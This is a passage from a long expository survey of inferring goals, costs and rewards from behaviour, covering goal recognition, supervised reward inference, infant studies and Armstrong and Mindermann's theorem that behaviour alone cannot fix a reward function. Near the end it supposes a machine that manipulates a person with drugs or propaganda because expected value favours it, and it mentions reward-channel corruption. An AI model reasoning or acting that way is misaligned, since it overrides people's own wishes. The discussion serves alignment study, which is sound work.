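The samples were small, and the full version of *GRAIL* gives wide confidence intervals. With six goals and 10% of an efficient path observed, the 95% interval is 0.39 to 0.63 for GRAQL and 0.23 to 0.51 for behavioural cloning. The wasted turns added the same cost for every goal, so a method that compares costs should rank the goals as if the turns had not happened. Elhadad and colleagues did not test such a method, so GRAQL's poor results don't show that every method based on efficient behaviour would fail here.

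They also tested a simulated robot arm reaching for one of four targets, with only 2% of its path visible. Behavioural cloning beat DRACO at every level of noise. This may well be because its policies learned from the same controller that produced the test paths, while DRACO trained its own policies with a different algorithm. The noise was random, so it contained no habit for behavioural cloning to learn.

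Behavioural cloning was also faster than GRAQL, taking about 5 seconds per goal on the grid compared with about 300. But all the biases were artificial, and the agent faced the same surroundings in training and testing. An observer using GRAIL also needs new examples for each new goal, whereas one with a planner can recognise a goal that nobody has pursued before.

### An earlier attempt to learn the planner

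In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues had tried to avoid this limitation by learning the planner, which is how an agent turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the planner can work backwards from a new policy to a reward function that was not in the training examples.

Their planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. When some rewards were known, they trained it on 7,000 grid worlds until its policies matched the agent's. They then kept the network fixed and, for each of 1,000 other worlds, adjusted the reward function until the network produced the observed policy.

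When no rewards were known, the researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the reward functions together on 8,000 worlds. The initial training assumes that the agent is nearly optimal. When it was left out, the inferred rewards led to only 3% of the available reward, because nothing steered the method away from wrong combinations, such as a planner that minimises reward paired with a reward function whose sign is flipped.

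The researchers simulated six agents: one optimal, two with hyperbolic discounting, one short-sighted, one overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one underconfident about this. They also made a noisy version of each using the softmax rule. The table shows the reward an optimal planner would get by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns average the results for individual agents.

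| Observer's method | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network trained to imitate a softmax agent | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Exact planning calculation, no learned biases | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

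With known rewards, learning the planner scored about 10 points higher than assuming the softmax rule and 22 points higher than assuming optimality. But for agents without noise, assuming optimality did just as well as learning the planner. Shah and colleagues suggest that these agents still eventually reached the most valuable square, which was enough to reveal its location.

They conclude that the loss from planning with an approximate network is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their evidence is the optimal agent, for which the exact calculation scored 98.1 and the planner learned from known rewards scored 86.9. Learning compares better on the averages, because the exact calculation did very badly on several noisy agents. However, the observer had unusually good data, which showed what each agent would do in every square of the grid.

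### From behaviour straight to rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner. Their training data consist of many tasks, each with some of the agent's paths and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One network condenses the paths into a summary of the task. Another takes that summary and a state, and predicts the state's reward. Training minimises the average of

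(predicted reward − true reward)²

over all the labelled states. On a new task, the observer supplies only the agent's paths and gets back a reward function, which it can use to train a robot.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough training tasks, the predictions approach the average true reward among tasks in which the agent would behave as observed, because this average minimises squared error. They also prove that planning for this average earns the highest expected reward possible given the same observations. A plan's total reward is a sum of rewards, so its expected value depends only on the average reward in each state.

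If the walker gets a reward of 10 for arriving at his destination and we see him take the stairs, the 40 known trips imply an average reward of 7.8 at A and 2.2 at B. His destination is still uncertain, so these averages weight each possibility by its probability.

The proof holds even if the agent does not behave sensibly. It assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, that the labelled states cover everywhere the agent might go, that the networks can represent the right answer, and that training finds it. In practice, nobody can guarantee that training a large network will find the right answer.

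The main tests used a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task. In one test, the demonstrator gestured towards where an object should go without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true rewards, on a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means the object is at the goal throughout.

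In another test, the demonstrator circled the mirror image of the goal. The inferred rewards led to a score of 0.93 on a reaching task, compared with 0.96 for the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored zero or less on all these tasks, since they copied the misleading movements and had no labels to correct them.

The method needs many labels. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the score after circling demonstrations fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for moving an object. Small errors in the inferred rewards can badly hurt performance because a robot trained to maximise those rewards may exploit the errors. Predicting the goal's position instead of a reward function was more robust. With the same 80 tasks and one goal label for each, it scored 0.93 for reaching and 0.76 for moving an object, although it relied on ready-made controllers to carry out the movements.

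Schwarzer and colleagues also reran Shah and colleagues' test, using 5,000 worlds for training and 2,000 for checking progress. For every kind of agent, their method came close to the maximum reward and matched or beat the learned planner. The gains in 2019 therefore seem to have been modest more because planning networks are hard to train and invert than because the labelled examples lacked information.

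### Who knows the goals in the examples?

The researchers in these experiments knew the goals because they had programmed the agents. Outside a simulator, the easiest way to label a goal is to use the place where the agent ended up, but this label is wrong whenever the agent fails or gives in to temptation. If the observer labels every visit to the doughnut shop as a trip to get doughnuts, it will never learn that the agent set out for the café on some of those trips.

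The observer could instead ask people what they were trying to do, or assign them goals. But people may misreport their goals, and they may not pursue an assigned goal as they would their own. Any of these labels depends on a judgement about what counts as the goal, which behaviour alone does not supply. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to estimate the labels from less direct evidence, such as occasional ratings, stated preferences or facial expressions.

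### Whether habits carry over

Habits learned from the examples must also apply to the new task. Shah and colleagues assume that an agent plans the same way in similar environments, but acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone may plan carefully at chess but forget their key when leaving the house.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained on a large set of simulated agents without assuming any were rational. The network learned to infer goals, costs and, to some extent, false beliefs. But the paper cites evidence that standard networks have trouble representing false beliefs, and argues that some built-in structure is probably necessary.

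*AGENT* (2021) tested an extended version of that network on animated scenes. The network was shown an agent pursuing an object, then had to identify the more surprising of two later videos. In one surprising video, for example, the agent still jumped after an obstacle had been removed. The paper compared the network with an inverse-planning model that had built-in knowledge of physics and assumed that agents weigh rewards against costs.

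| Scenes in the test | Learned network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| Same types as in training | 90% | 96% |
| A type left out of training | 65% | 94% |
| A whole scenario left out of training | 71% | 94% |

When the researchers trained the network without scenes in which an agent passes through a wall, it correctly ranked only 5% of the pairs with such scenes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The test favoured inverse planning, since all the agents were rational, and the network learned to predict paths without any goal labels. The result is still a warning that good performance on familiar tasks can hide a failure to generalise.

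Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, found a similar difference in simulated driving. A robot car had to merge in front of another driver, which required predicting how that driver would respond. One version used a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly. Another assumed that the driver was maximising a reward function and learned the function's weights.

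The reward-based version needed less data and transferred better to a new situation, even when the simulated driver departed from the version's assumptions. The network did worse partly because of the kind of data it had, since even a lot of data did not help unless it included the situations that a good merge would create. However, Swamy and colleagues attribute some of the reward-based version's success to luck, because its wrong predictions happened to work well with the robot's short planning horizon.

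The walker's record has the same weakness. If the council paves the muddy lane to A, the record will still predict that he takes the stairs on nine trips out of ten. If he was avoiding the mud, he will probably switch to the lane, but if he likes the view, he will probably keep using the stairs. The 40 known trips fit both explanations equally well. To predict what he will do now, the observer needs to know how much the mud deterred him.

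## Inferring action costs together with goals

Economists face the problem of the newly paved lane on a larger scale. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and where the tax has varied so little that past sales can't show how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what buyers wanted from a car under the existing tax, then used those preferences to predict the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

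Another reason to infer costs is that they differ between agents. Climbing a flight of stairs is easy for a teenager but very hard for someone with a bad knee, so an observer who assumes the same cost for both will misinterpret the behaviour of at least one of them.

Effort is also evidence of how much an agent wants something. Someone who crosses the city for a particular loaf of bread probably likes it more than someone who buys it next door. Goal recognition with fixed costs discards this evidence, because it subtracts the cost of the cheapest plan for each goal from the cost of the observed behaviour. Both shoppers took the cheapest route to their loaf, so the difference is 0 for both.

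### The naive utility calculus

An observer can treat rewards and costs as two unknowns and infer them together:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) × P(R, C)

R is the agent's rewards, C is its costs, A is the actions it took, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior probability of each combination of rewards and costs. The observer finds the probability of a particular reward by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it.

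Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose that people reason roughly like this from early childhood. On their account, people assume that an agent compares plans by their utility:

utility = reward of the outcome − cost of the actions

The agent usually picks the plan with the highest utility, and does nothing if every plan costs more than it is worth. The softmax rule allows for errors, which are most likely when two plans have similar utilities. An agent that keeps switching between two options therefore probably values them about equally after subtracting their costs.

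"Naive" refers to the observer, because the theory describes what ordinary people assume about one another. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that people's real choices often depart from those assumptions.

Some costs depend on the person, while others follow the same pattern for everyone. For example, a longer walk takes more effort than a shorter one. An observer who knows the general pattern can attribute whatever it doesn't explain to the individual. People also act on the costs and rewards they expect, which may be wrong. In one experiment, four-year-olds watched two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one of the puppets said "yuck". The children correctly identified that puppet as the one that had never seen the fruits before.

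### What accepting or refusing reveals

Suppose an observer knows the cost of an action but not the reward the agent gets from its outcome. The reward is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, so its average is 5.5. The agent acts only if the reward is greater than the cost.

| What the agent does | Possible rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a cost of 2 | 3 to 10 | 6.5 |
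| Accepts a cost of 8 | 9 or 10 | 9.5 |
| Refuses a cost of 2 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 |
| Refuses a cost of 8 | 1 to 8 | 4.5 |

Acting at the high cost narrows the reward to two values, while acting at the low cost rules out only two. A refusal, however, narrows the reward more when the cost is low. Someone who won't cross the room for a biscuit clearly doesn't want it much, but a person who is fond of biscuits might still refuse to cross the city for one.

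The same reasoning applies to simple actions such as reaching into a box. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe a study in which 20-month-olds saw someone take three toy frogs in a row from a box. The children inferred that the person preferred frogs if the box held mostly ducks, but not if it held mostly frogs. Picking out something rare takes more time and attention, so the person probably had a reason to do it.

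### Ten-month-old infants

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants can infer an agent's preferences from its effort before they can walk or talk. They showed 80 infants animations of an agent and two target characters. In the first experiment, one target called out, the agent turned towards it, and a barrier fell between them. The agent then either jumped over the barrier or went back.

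For one target, the agent jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. For the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If the barriers cost 1, 2 and 3, the first target must be worth between 1 and 2 to the agent and the second between 2 and 3. The numbers of jumps and refusals were the same for both targets, and every jump took the same time, so an infant could not identify the preferred target by counting or timing the jumps.

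The infants then saw the agent between the two targets on level ground, where both were equally easy to reach. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so if these infants had inferred the agent's preference, they should have looked longer when it went to the target it had made less effort to reach.

Higher barriers also meant longer and faster jumps, so the infants could have been responding to distance or speed. The second experiment replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness to control for this. The third used gaps of different widths, so the agent no longer had to climb higher for the target it preferred.

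| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when the agent chose the target it had made less effort to reach | Looking time when it chose the other target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations across the three experiments and was statistically significant in each. The researchers had predicted its direction in advance for the ramps and gaps. Liu, Ullman and colleagues conclude that infants have an abstract idea of cost that covers jumping, climbing and leaping. They also compared several computational models and found that only a model with abstract costs and rewards could explain both these results and earlier ones.

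A simpler explanation is possible. The agent crossed a medium obstacle for one target and refused a medium obstacle for the other, so an infant could work out the preference by comparing just those two events, without weighing different costs against each other.

*Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) reported evidence against this explanation for the results of a later experiment with the same design. All four of the 2017 researchers worked on the new study, which varied danger instead of effort. The agent made identical jumps over trenches of different depths and never fell. Thirty-two 13-month-olds looked for 24.6 seconds when the agent chose the target for which it had risked less, and 21.5 seconds when it chose the other. For 32 ten-month-olds, the times were not reliably different, at 19.5 and 19.2 seconds.

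A deep trench takes no more effort to jump than a shallow one, so this result isn't a failed replication of the 2017 result. The two age groups did not differ significantly on this task, so it isn't a clear sign of development between 10 and 13 months either. A separate test measured whether infants expect an agent to choose the shallower of two trenches. Ten-month-olds seemed to expect this in the laboratory but not in a later version run over video calls. Older infants expected it in both versions.

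*Dangerous Ground* gives two ways to include danger in the utility formula. Danger could be an extra cost that belongs to the action itself. Or the observer could consider everything that might happen:

utility = Σ P(outcome | action) × R(outcome) − C(action)

where a fall has a negative reward. The second version requires an infant to imagine a fall that never occurs, and the looking times can't show which version is right.

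Other experiments also suggest that infants expect agents to avoid unnecessary costs, but this expectation may have limits. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds when an agent took the costlier of two ways to reach the same goal, and 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one. But *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* found no sign that infants expected a helper to choose whichever of two actions would save another agent more effort. The paper suggests that infants may have counted both actions as helping.

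### Adults' judgements of costs and rewards

Adults can give numerical ratings, so researchers can compare their inferences with a model's in more detail. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults watched an agent cross a map with different kinds of terrain. The agent could collect either of two packages on its way, or neither. The researchers varied the agent's path, the terrain and the positions of the packages.

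On one map, the model inferred from a single path that blue terrain was easier to cross than pink and that the agent valued a white package more than an orange one. Leaving a package behind is informative here because the observer can see how large a detour the agent would have needed to collect it.

*The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions*, another paper with the same main title, found that this kind of model matched people's judgements better than models that only infer goals. That is plausible, since a model that only infers goals can't represent an agent that wants a package but not enough to cross difficult ground for it. As with Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, though, this doesn't show that people's judgements would be correct for real agents.

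### Working out costs from movement

When someone reaches for a cup, the goal is obvious, but the reason the hand follows a particular path at a particular speed is less clear. Optimal control is the mathematics of finding the movement with the lowest total cost. Inverse optimal control starts with a recorded movement and looks for the costs that would give that movement the lowest total.

Researchers usually begin with a list of possible costs, such as time, effort and jerkiness, and give each a weight. A program calculates the best movement for those weights and compares it with the recorded movement. It then adjusts the weights and repeats until the two movements match as closely as possible.

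A simple case needs no program. Suppose a hand moves in a straight line, starting and ending at rest, and the person minimises

w × time + total squared acceleration

where w is how much they mind each second of delay, and the second term adds up the squared acceleration over the whole movement as a rough measure of effort. The least effortful way to cover a distance D in a time T has a total squared acceleration of 12 × D² / T³. Moving faster saves time but takes much more effort. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives the best compromise, at which

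w = 36 × D² / T⁴

If the hand covers 0.3 metres in 0.6 seconds, w is 25. The observer can now predict that the same person will take 1.2 seconds to cover 1.2 metres, and check whether they do.

The movement reveals only how much the person minds delay relative to effort, because someone who minded both twice as much would move their hand in the same way. The method will also return a best-fitting w even if people care about something other than delay and effort, so the observer needs to check the model against details that were not used in the estimate. For example, the model predicts that the hand's speed over time will follow a parabola, but real reaching movements tend to start and stop more gently. This is one reason researchers often include a cost for sudden changes in acceleration.

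The Google Maps project applied the same idea to journeys whose destinations were known.

### When the observer doesn't know how actions work

So far, the observer has known what each action does but not its cost. A goal recogniser may also have an incomplete model of the actions. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, give the example of lighting a gas cooker, which may or may not require the cook to press a spark button. They assume that the agent knows how its actions work but the observer doesn't.

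The observer marks some of an action's conditions and effects as possible instead of certain. Each possible condition or effect may or may not be real, so K of them give 2^K possible models of the world. Two possible conditions and three possible effects already give 32 models, and planning separately in every model soon becomes impractical as K grows.

Pereira and Meneguzzi avoid this by adapting landmark counting, which scores each goal by the share of its landmarks the agent has achieved. Landmarks are facts that any plan for the goal must achieve. Their program finds them by ignoring conditions that might not be necessary and assuming that every possible helpful effect occurs. It also looks for missed landmarks after each observed action. The simpler of their two methods keeps the usual score, while the other gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share.

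They tested both methods on 15 planning domains after making between 20% and 80% of each model uncertain. The table shows results for the simpler method in four domains when the observer saw half of the agent's actions. Each entry gives how often the recogniser's answers included the true goal, followed by the average number of goals it returned.

| Domain | Average number of candidate goals | 20% of the model uncertain | 80% of the model uncertain |
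|---|---|---|---|
| Dock-worker robots | 7.3 | 50.0%, 1.27 goals | 84.1%, 2.58 goals |
| Logistics | 10.5 | 81.5%, 1.31 goals | 92.6%, 2.23 goals |
| Computer intrusion | 16.7 | 93.7%, 1.15 goals | 31.4%, 2.18 goals |
| Kitchen tasks | 3.0 | 53.3%, 1.07 goals | 48.9%, 1.33 goals |

In the first two domains, the recogniser's answers include the true goal more often when its model of the actions is less complete, partly because it returns more goals. The most extreme case is a grid puzzle with 80% of the model uncertain and a tenth of the actions visible. The true goal was among the answers 99.1% of the time, but the recogniser returned an average of 7.58 goals out of 8.7. Pereira and Meneguzzi acknowledge that false positives increase as the model becomes less complete, because the recogniser finds fewer landmarks that distinguish the goals.

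A fuller, Bayesian solution would infer the model along with the goal, much as the naive utility calculus infers costs along with rewards. If an agent lights the cooker without touching the spark button, the observer learns that the button is unnecessary. Pereira and Meneguzzi leave this approach for future work.

An observer could also learn how the world works from past observations. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, trained neural networks to predict the results of continuous actions, such as steering a vehicle, and used those predictions in recognisers that compare costs. Errors in the learned model affect the estimated costs, and so can change the inferred goal.

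### Three reasons for a refusal

A person who refuses to do something may not want the result, may find the action too costly, or may be unable to do it. An observer often can't tell which explanation is right from a single refusal.

Suppose a woman looks at a jar of jam on a high shelf and leaves it there. The jam is worth either 2 or 6 to her, and climbing up costs her either 4 or 8. The observer considers all four combinations equally likely and uses the softmax rule with β = 1, giving inaction a value of 0. She then refuses with probability

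P(refuse | R, C) = 1 / (1 + exp(R − C))

| Value of the jam | Cost of climbing | Probability of refusing | Probability after she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.31 |

The observer can nearly rule out that she both loves jam and climbs easily. But it can't tell whether she climbs easily but doesn't much want the jam, or loves jam but finds climbing hard, because the reward minus the cost is −2 in both cases. The probability that she doesn't much want the jam rises only from 0.5 to 0.65, as does the probability that climbing is hard for her.

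A second situation can separate the two. Suppose she can also get the jam by walking to a shop, which the observer knows would cost her 4. If she goes, the probability that the jam is worth 6 to her rises to 0.80, and the probability that climbing is hard for her rises to 0.81. If she doesn't go, the probability that the jam is worth only 2 rises to 0.93. The probability that climbing is hard falls back to 0.55, since her lack of interest now explains why she left the jar on the shelf.

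This works because the observer already knew how costly the walk would be for her. Inability is the extreme case, where the cost is too high for any reward to make up for it. If she can't climb at all, the observer can't learn from her leaving the jar whether she likes jam.

Children consider both an agent's choices and the costs of its options when they infer what it prefers. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2015), in *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, tested 96 children aged five and six in four experiments. In one, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet had chosen each treat once, the children said that it preferred crackers, which it had chosen when the costs were equal.

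In another experiment, the children already knew that one puppet preferred crackers and the other liked crackers and cookies equally. Both puppets took the cookies when the cookies were on a low box and the crackers were on a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

Even two-year-olds seem to take ability into account when they judge a refusal. In one study, they watched one puppet start a musical toy on the first try and another start it only after several tries. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children still preferred to play with the more capable puppet, but now judged the less capable one nicer.

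Adults can misjudge another person's goals when they don't know that person's costs. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people may read too much into a friend's failure to help with something that looks easy. The friend may have planned badly, or helping may have cost them more than it seemed.

An observer must also decide whether an action is costly at all. A person might climb a hill for the view and dislike the climb, or enjoy the climb and not care about the view. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this one fails. In an experiment they describe, infants watched an adult turn on a light with their head. The infants were more likely to copy this if the adult's hands had been free, presumably because someone who could have used a hand must have had a reason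 to use their head. That inference assumes that using a hand is easier, which the infants could not have learned from watching the adult.

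## The case that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals

Suppose an observer had watched the walker on every route and in all weathers until it could predict his every step. Armstrong and Mindermann start with an observer like this. It knows the agent's whole policy, even for states that never arise, and how the world responds to each action, so more watching would teach it nothing. They prove that even this observer can't work out from the policy alone what the agent wants.

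One approach models a person as a planner–reward pair, (p, R), but the observer sees only the resulting policy π. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, and the observer has to find the right pair among all the compatible ones. This is like trying to work out the first of two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. The first number could be anything except 0.

An observer who doesn't know the agent's planner can't rule out any reward function. Knowing the planner narrows the possibilities, but several reward functions can still lead to the same policy, as Rawat and Rust explain.

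### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. One such planner returns π for every reward function. They also prove that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function, and it can rule out only the planners that could never have produced it.

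The proof's planner ignores the reward function, which may look like a cheat, but the proof would also work with a planner that chose perfectly for every reward function except R and followed π when given R. Nobody would believe in such a planner, but our reasons for doubting it come from what we already assume about people.

Three compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

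- The indifferent planner follows π whatever the rewards are, and every reward is 0.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its reward function gives −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Reversing both signs in the second pair gives the third. All three are easy to check with the example of a walker who comes to two junctions. At the first he can take the stairs or the lane, and at the second he can turn left or right. The observer knows that he always takes the stairs and turns left.

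| Planner | Rewards for stairs and lane | Rewards for left and right | What the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Stairs, left (it ignores the rewards) |
| Greedy | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Stairs, left (the highest rewards) |
| Anti-greedy | −1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | Stairs, left (the lowest rewards) |

On the first account the walker wants nothing, so a helper would have no reason to do anything. On the second he does what he wants at every junction, so the helper should leave him alone. On the third he makes the wrong choice at both junctions, so the helper should stop him each time.

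### Half of the worst possible loss

Armstrong and Mindermann then ask how badly a helper could do by acting on the wrong reward function. They measure this by regret, which is the difference between the most reward that any policy could earn and the reward that the helper's policy earns:

regret(π, R) = (highest value possible under R) − (value of π under R)

Their bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong. In one of its examples, a household robot always receives the maximum reward signal in the shower. If any error in the signal is possible, the robot can't tell whether standing in the shower is worthless or the signal is wrong about everything else.

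The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Take any policy and any reward function R. Let M be the highest value that any policy could earn under R, m the lowest, and V the value that this policy earns. Its regret is M − V. Now reverse the sign of every reward. The best possible value becomes −m and this policy earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m gives

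largest regret of π over all R ≥ ½ × (largest regret of any policy over all R)

At the walker's first junction, for example, rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. A helper who always sends him up the stairs could lose the full 2. A helper who tosses a coin loses at most 1 on average, and no other rule does better in the worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which has any value. A machine that doesn't know which state is valuable can do no better than alternate between them, so it loses half the attainable value.

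The bound applies to the worst case over every possible reward function, so it means little to an observer with good reason to think most of them unlikely, for example because they are too complicated.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Results of this kind usually stop being an obstacle once the observer prefers simple explanations, a preference called Occam's razor. Infinitely many rules produce the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, but "add 2" is shorter than the others, so most people would expect 10 next. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that Occam's razor doesn't help an observer infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

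They measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Suppose the simplest pair compatible with a person's policy takes a million bits. A program can build the indifferent pair by using that simplest pair to generate the policy, wrapping the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and adding a reward of 0. The extra instructions are short, and the other two degenerate pairs are about as easy to build. If the extra instructions take at most 200 bits, all three degenerate pairs are at most 200 bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

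This step is a theorem, but a conditional one. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for any pair they like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if building a degenerate or sign-reversed pair from any compatible pair never adds more than c to the length. For c-reasonable languages they prove two results:

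- The three degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest compatible pair.
- Any compatible pair (p, R) is within c of its reversed version (−p, −R).

The claim that ordinary, "reasonable" languages have a small c is semi-formal. It is plausible because the instructions involved are as simple as "pick the largest", but what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

These two results alone don't show that simplicity favours the wrong answer. Under the usual conversion from length to probability, each extra bit halves a pair's prior, so a pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. If the sensible pair were the shortest, a gap well within c could be enough to distinguish it from the degenerate pairs. The reversed pair is harder to exclude, because a program that searches for the lowest number is about as short as one that searches for the highest.

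Armstrong and Mindermann's further claim, that any pair people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the simplest, is a conjecture. They give three arguments for it:

- A reasonable pair has to include a great deal of detail about bias. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such detail. The person's regret is always 0 under the first two and always 1 per step under the third. (The paper gives −1, but regret as it defines it can't be negative.)
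- Much of this detail isn't in the policy. Different people disagree about what is rational in the same puzzle, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Their judgements of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Choosing one reasonable pair therefore means choosing whose judgement to follow, and when.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a very long time without finding one.

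The first and third arguments are weaker than they look. Human behaviour is extremely complicated, so a pair can be complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. If the brain combines something like preferences with something like planning, the shortest program might do the same. The second argument addresses this objection because it concerns information that a program would need in addition to the policy. I think people's judgements of rationality contain such information, but nobody has measured how much.

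Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent pair among the simplest. Some people suggested to them requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a pair could meet this requirement by being indifferent in half the states and greedy in the other half, since mixing the two allows any division of complexity between planner and reward function.

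### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what the agent wants or what counts as its mistakes that observation can't supply. They show where these enter Bayes' rule. The probability of the policy under a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. It has no value until the observer decides how probable each planner is. An observer who assumes the softmax rule puts all the probability on softmax planners. One who learns from examples with known goals leaves part of the decision to whoever labelled the examples.

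They regard this as an instance of the is-ought problem in moral philosophy. David Hume argued that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further premise. Here the policy corresponds to the "is" and the reward function to the "ought". The comparison fits better when a machine is going to act on the answer, because deciding that a choice was a mistake then means deciding that the machine ought to do something else. In other cases it may seem strained, since what someone wants is ordinarily a fact about them.

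Suppose a machine could manipulate a person, using drugs or propaganda to change what they do. The person's new behaviour would fit two explanations. They might still be rational and now want different things, or they might want what they always wanted but have been overridden by the machine.

Even a machine that strongly favours the second reading might manipulate the person. Suppose leaving them alone is worth 5 on either reading. Manipulating them is worth nothing on the second reading but 1,000 on the first, because the machine can choose new desires that are very easy to satisfy. If the machine gives the first reading a probability of 1%, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. This is more than 5, so the machine will choose it.

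### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. We must then find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even for a simulated person making simple decisions in a toy world.

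Christiano writes that "the error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." His reason is that a system that predicts an expert perfectly can imitate the expert but can't do better. To do better, it needs a model of the expert's mistakes, which is the only way to determine which of the expert's choices to keep and which to discard.

Predictive accuracy, the usual basis for choosing between models, doesn't help to choose a model of mistakes. The walker takes the same stairs whether he prefers them or is making a mistake, so both explanations predict his route equally well. There is no obvious principle to use instead. Christiano suspects that the best principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a helpful machine to pursue.

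He makes an exception for narrow tasks where people are nearly rational and a simple model of error is about right. Driving from one place to another is one of his examples, and the results from Google Maps support him. He doubts that this approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

Christiano's claim is weaker than Armstrong and Mindermann's, since he argues only that the problem is hard and that ordinary progress in machine learning won't solve it. He thinks cognitive science might one day provide an answer, but is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

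### Replies that supply an assumption

The most natural objection is that people infer one another's goals all the time. Observers tend to agree with each other, the person they are judging often agrees too, and their inferences help them predict what that person will do next. In response, Armstrong suggests in *Is my result wrong* that people share roughly the same mental machinery for empathy, so two observers who see the same behaviour reach similar conclusions, and the person they are observing reaches a similar conclusion by looking inward. On this account, the theorem is correct, but people can still infer goals from behaviour because they already share the assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour alone.

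Armstrong adds that this machinery works only in familiar situations and varies between people. Americans, for example, tend to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians give more weight to the circumstances. The shared assumptions can also enter a machine without anyone noticing. Programmers might train a network to detect clickbait by correcting it until the results look right. Clickbait is something people click on but don't really want to read, so with every correction the programmers are deciding which clicks were mistakes.

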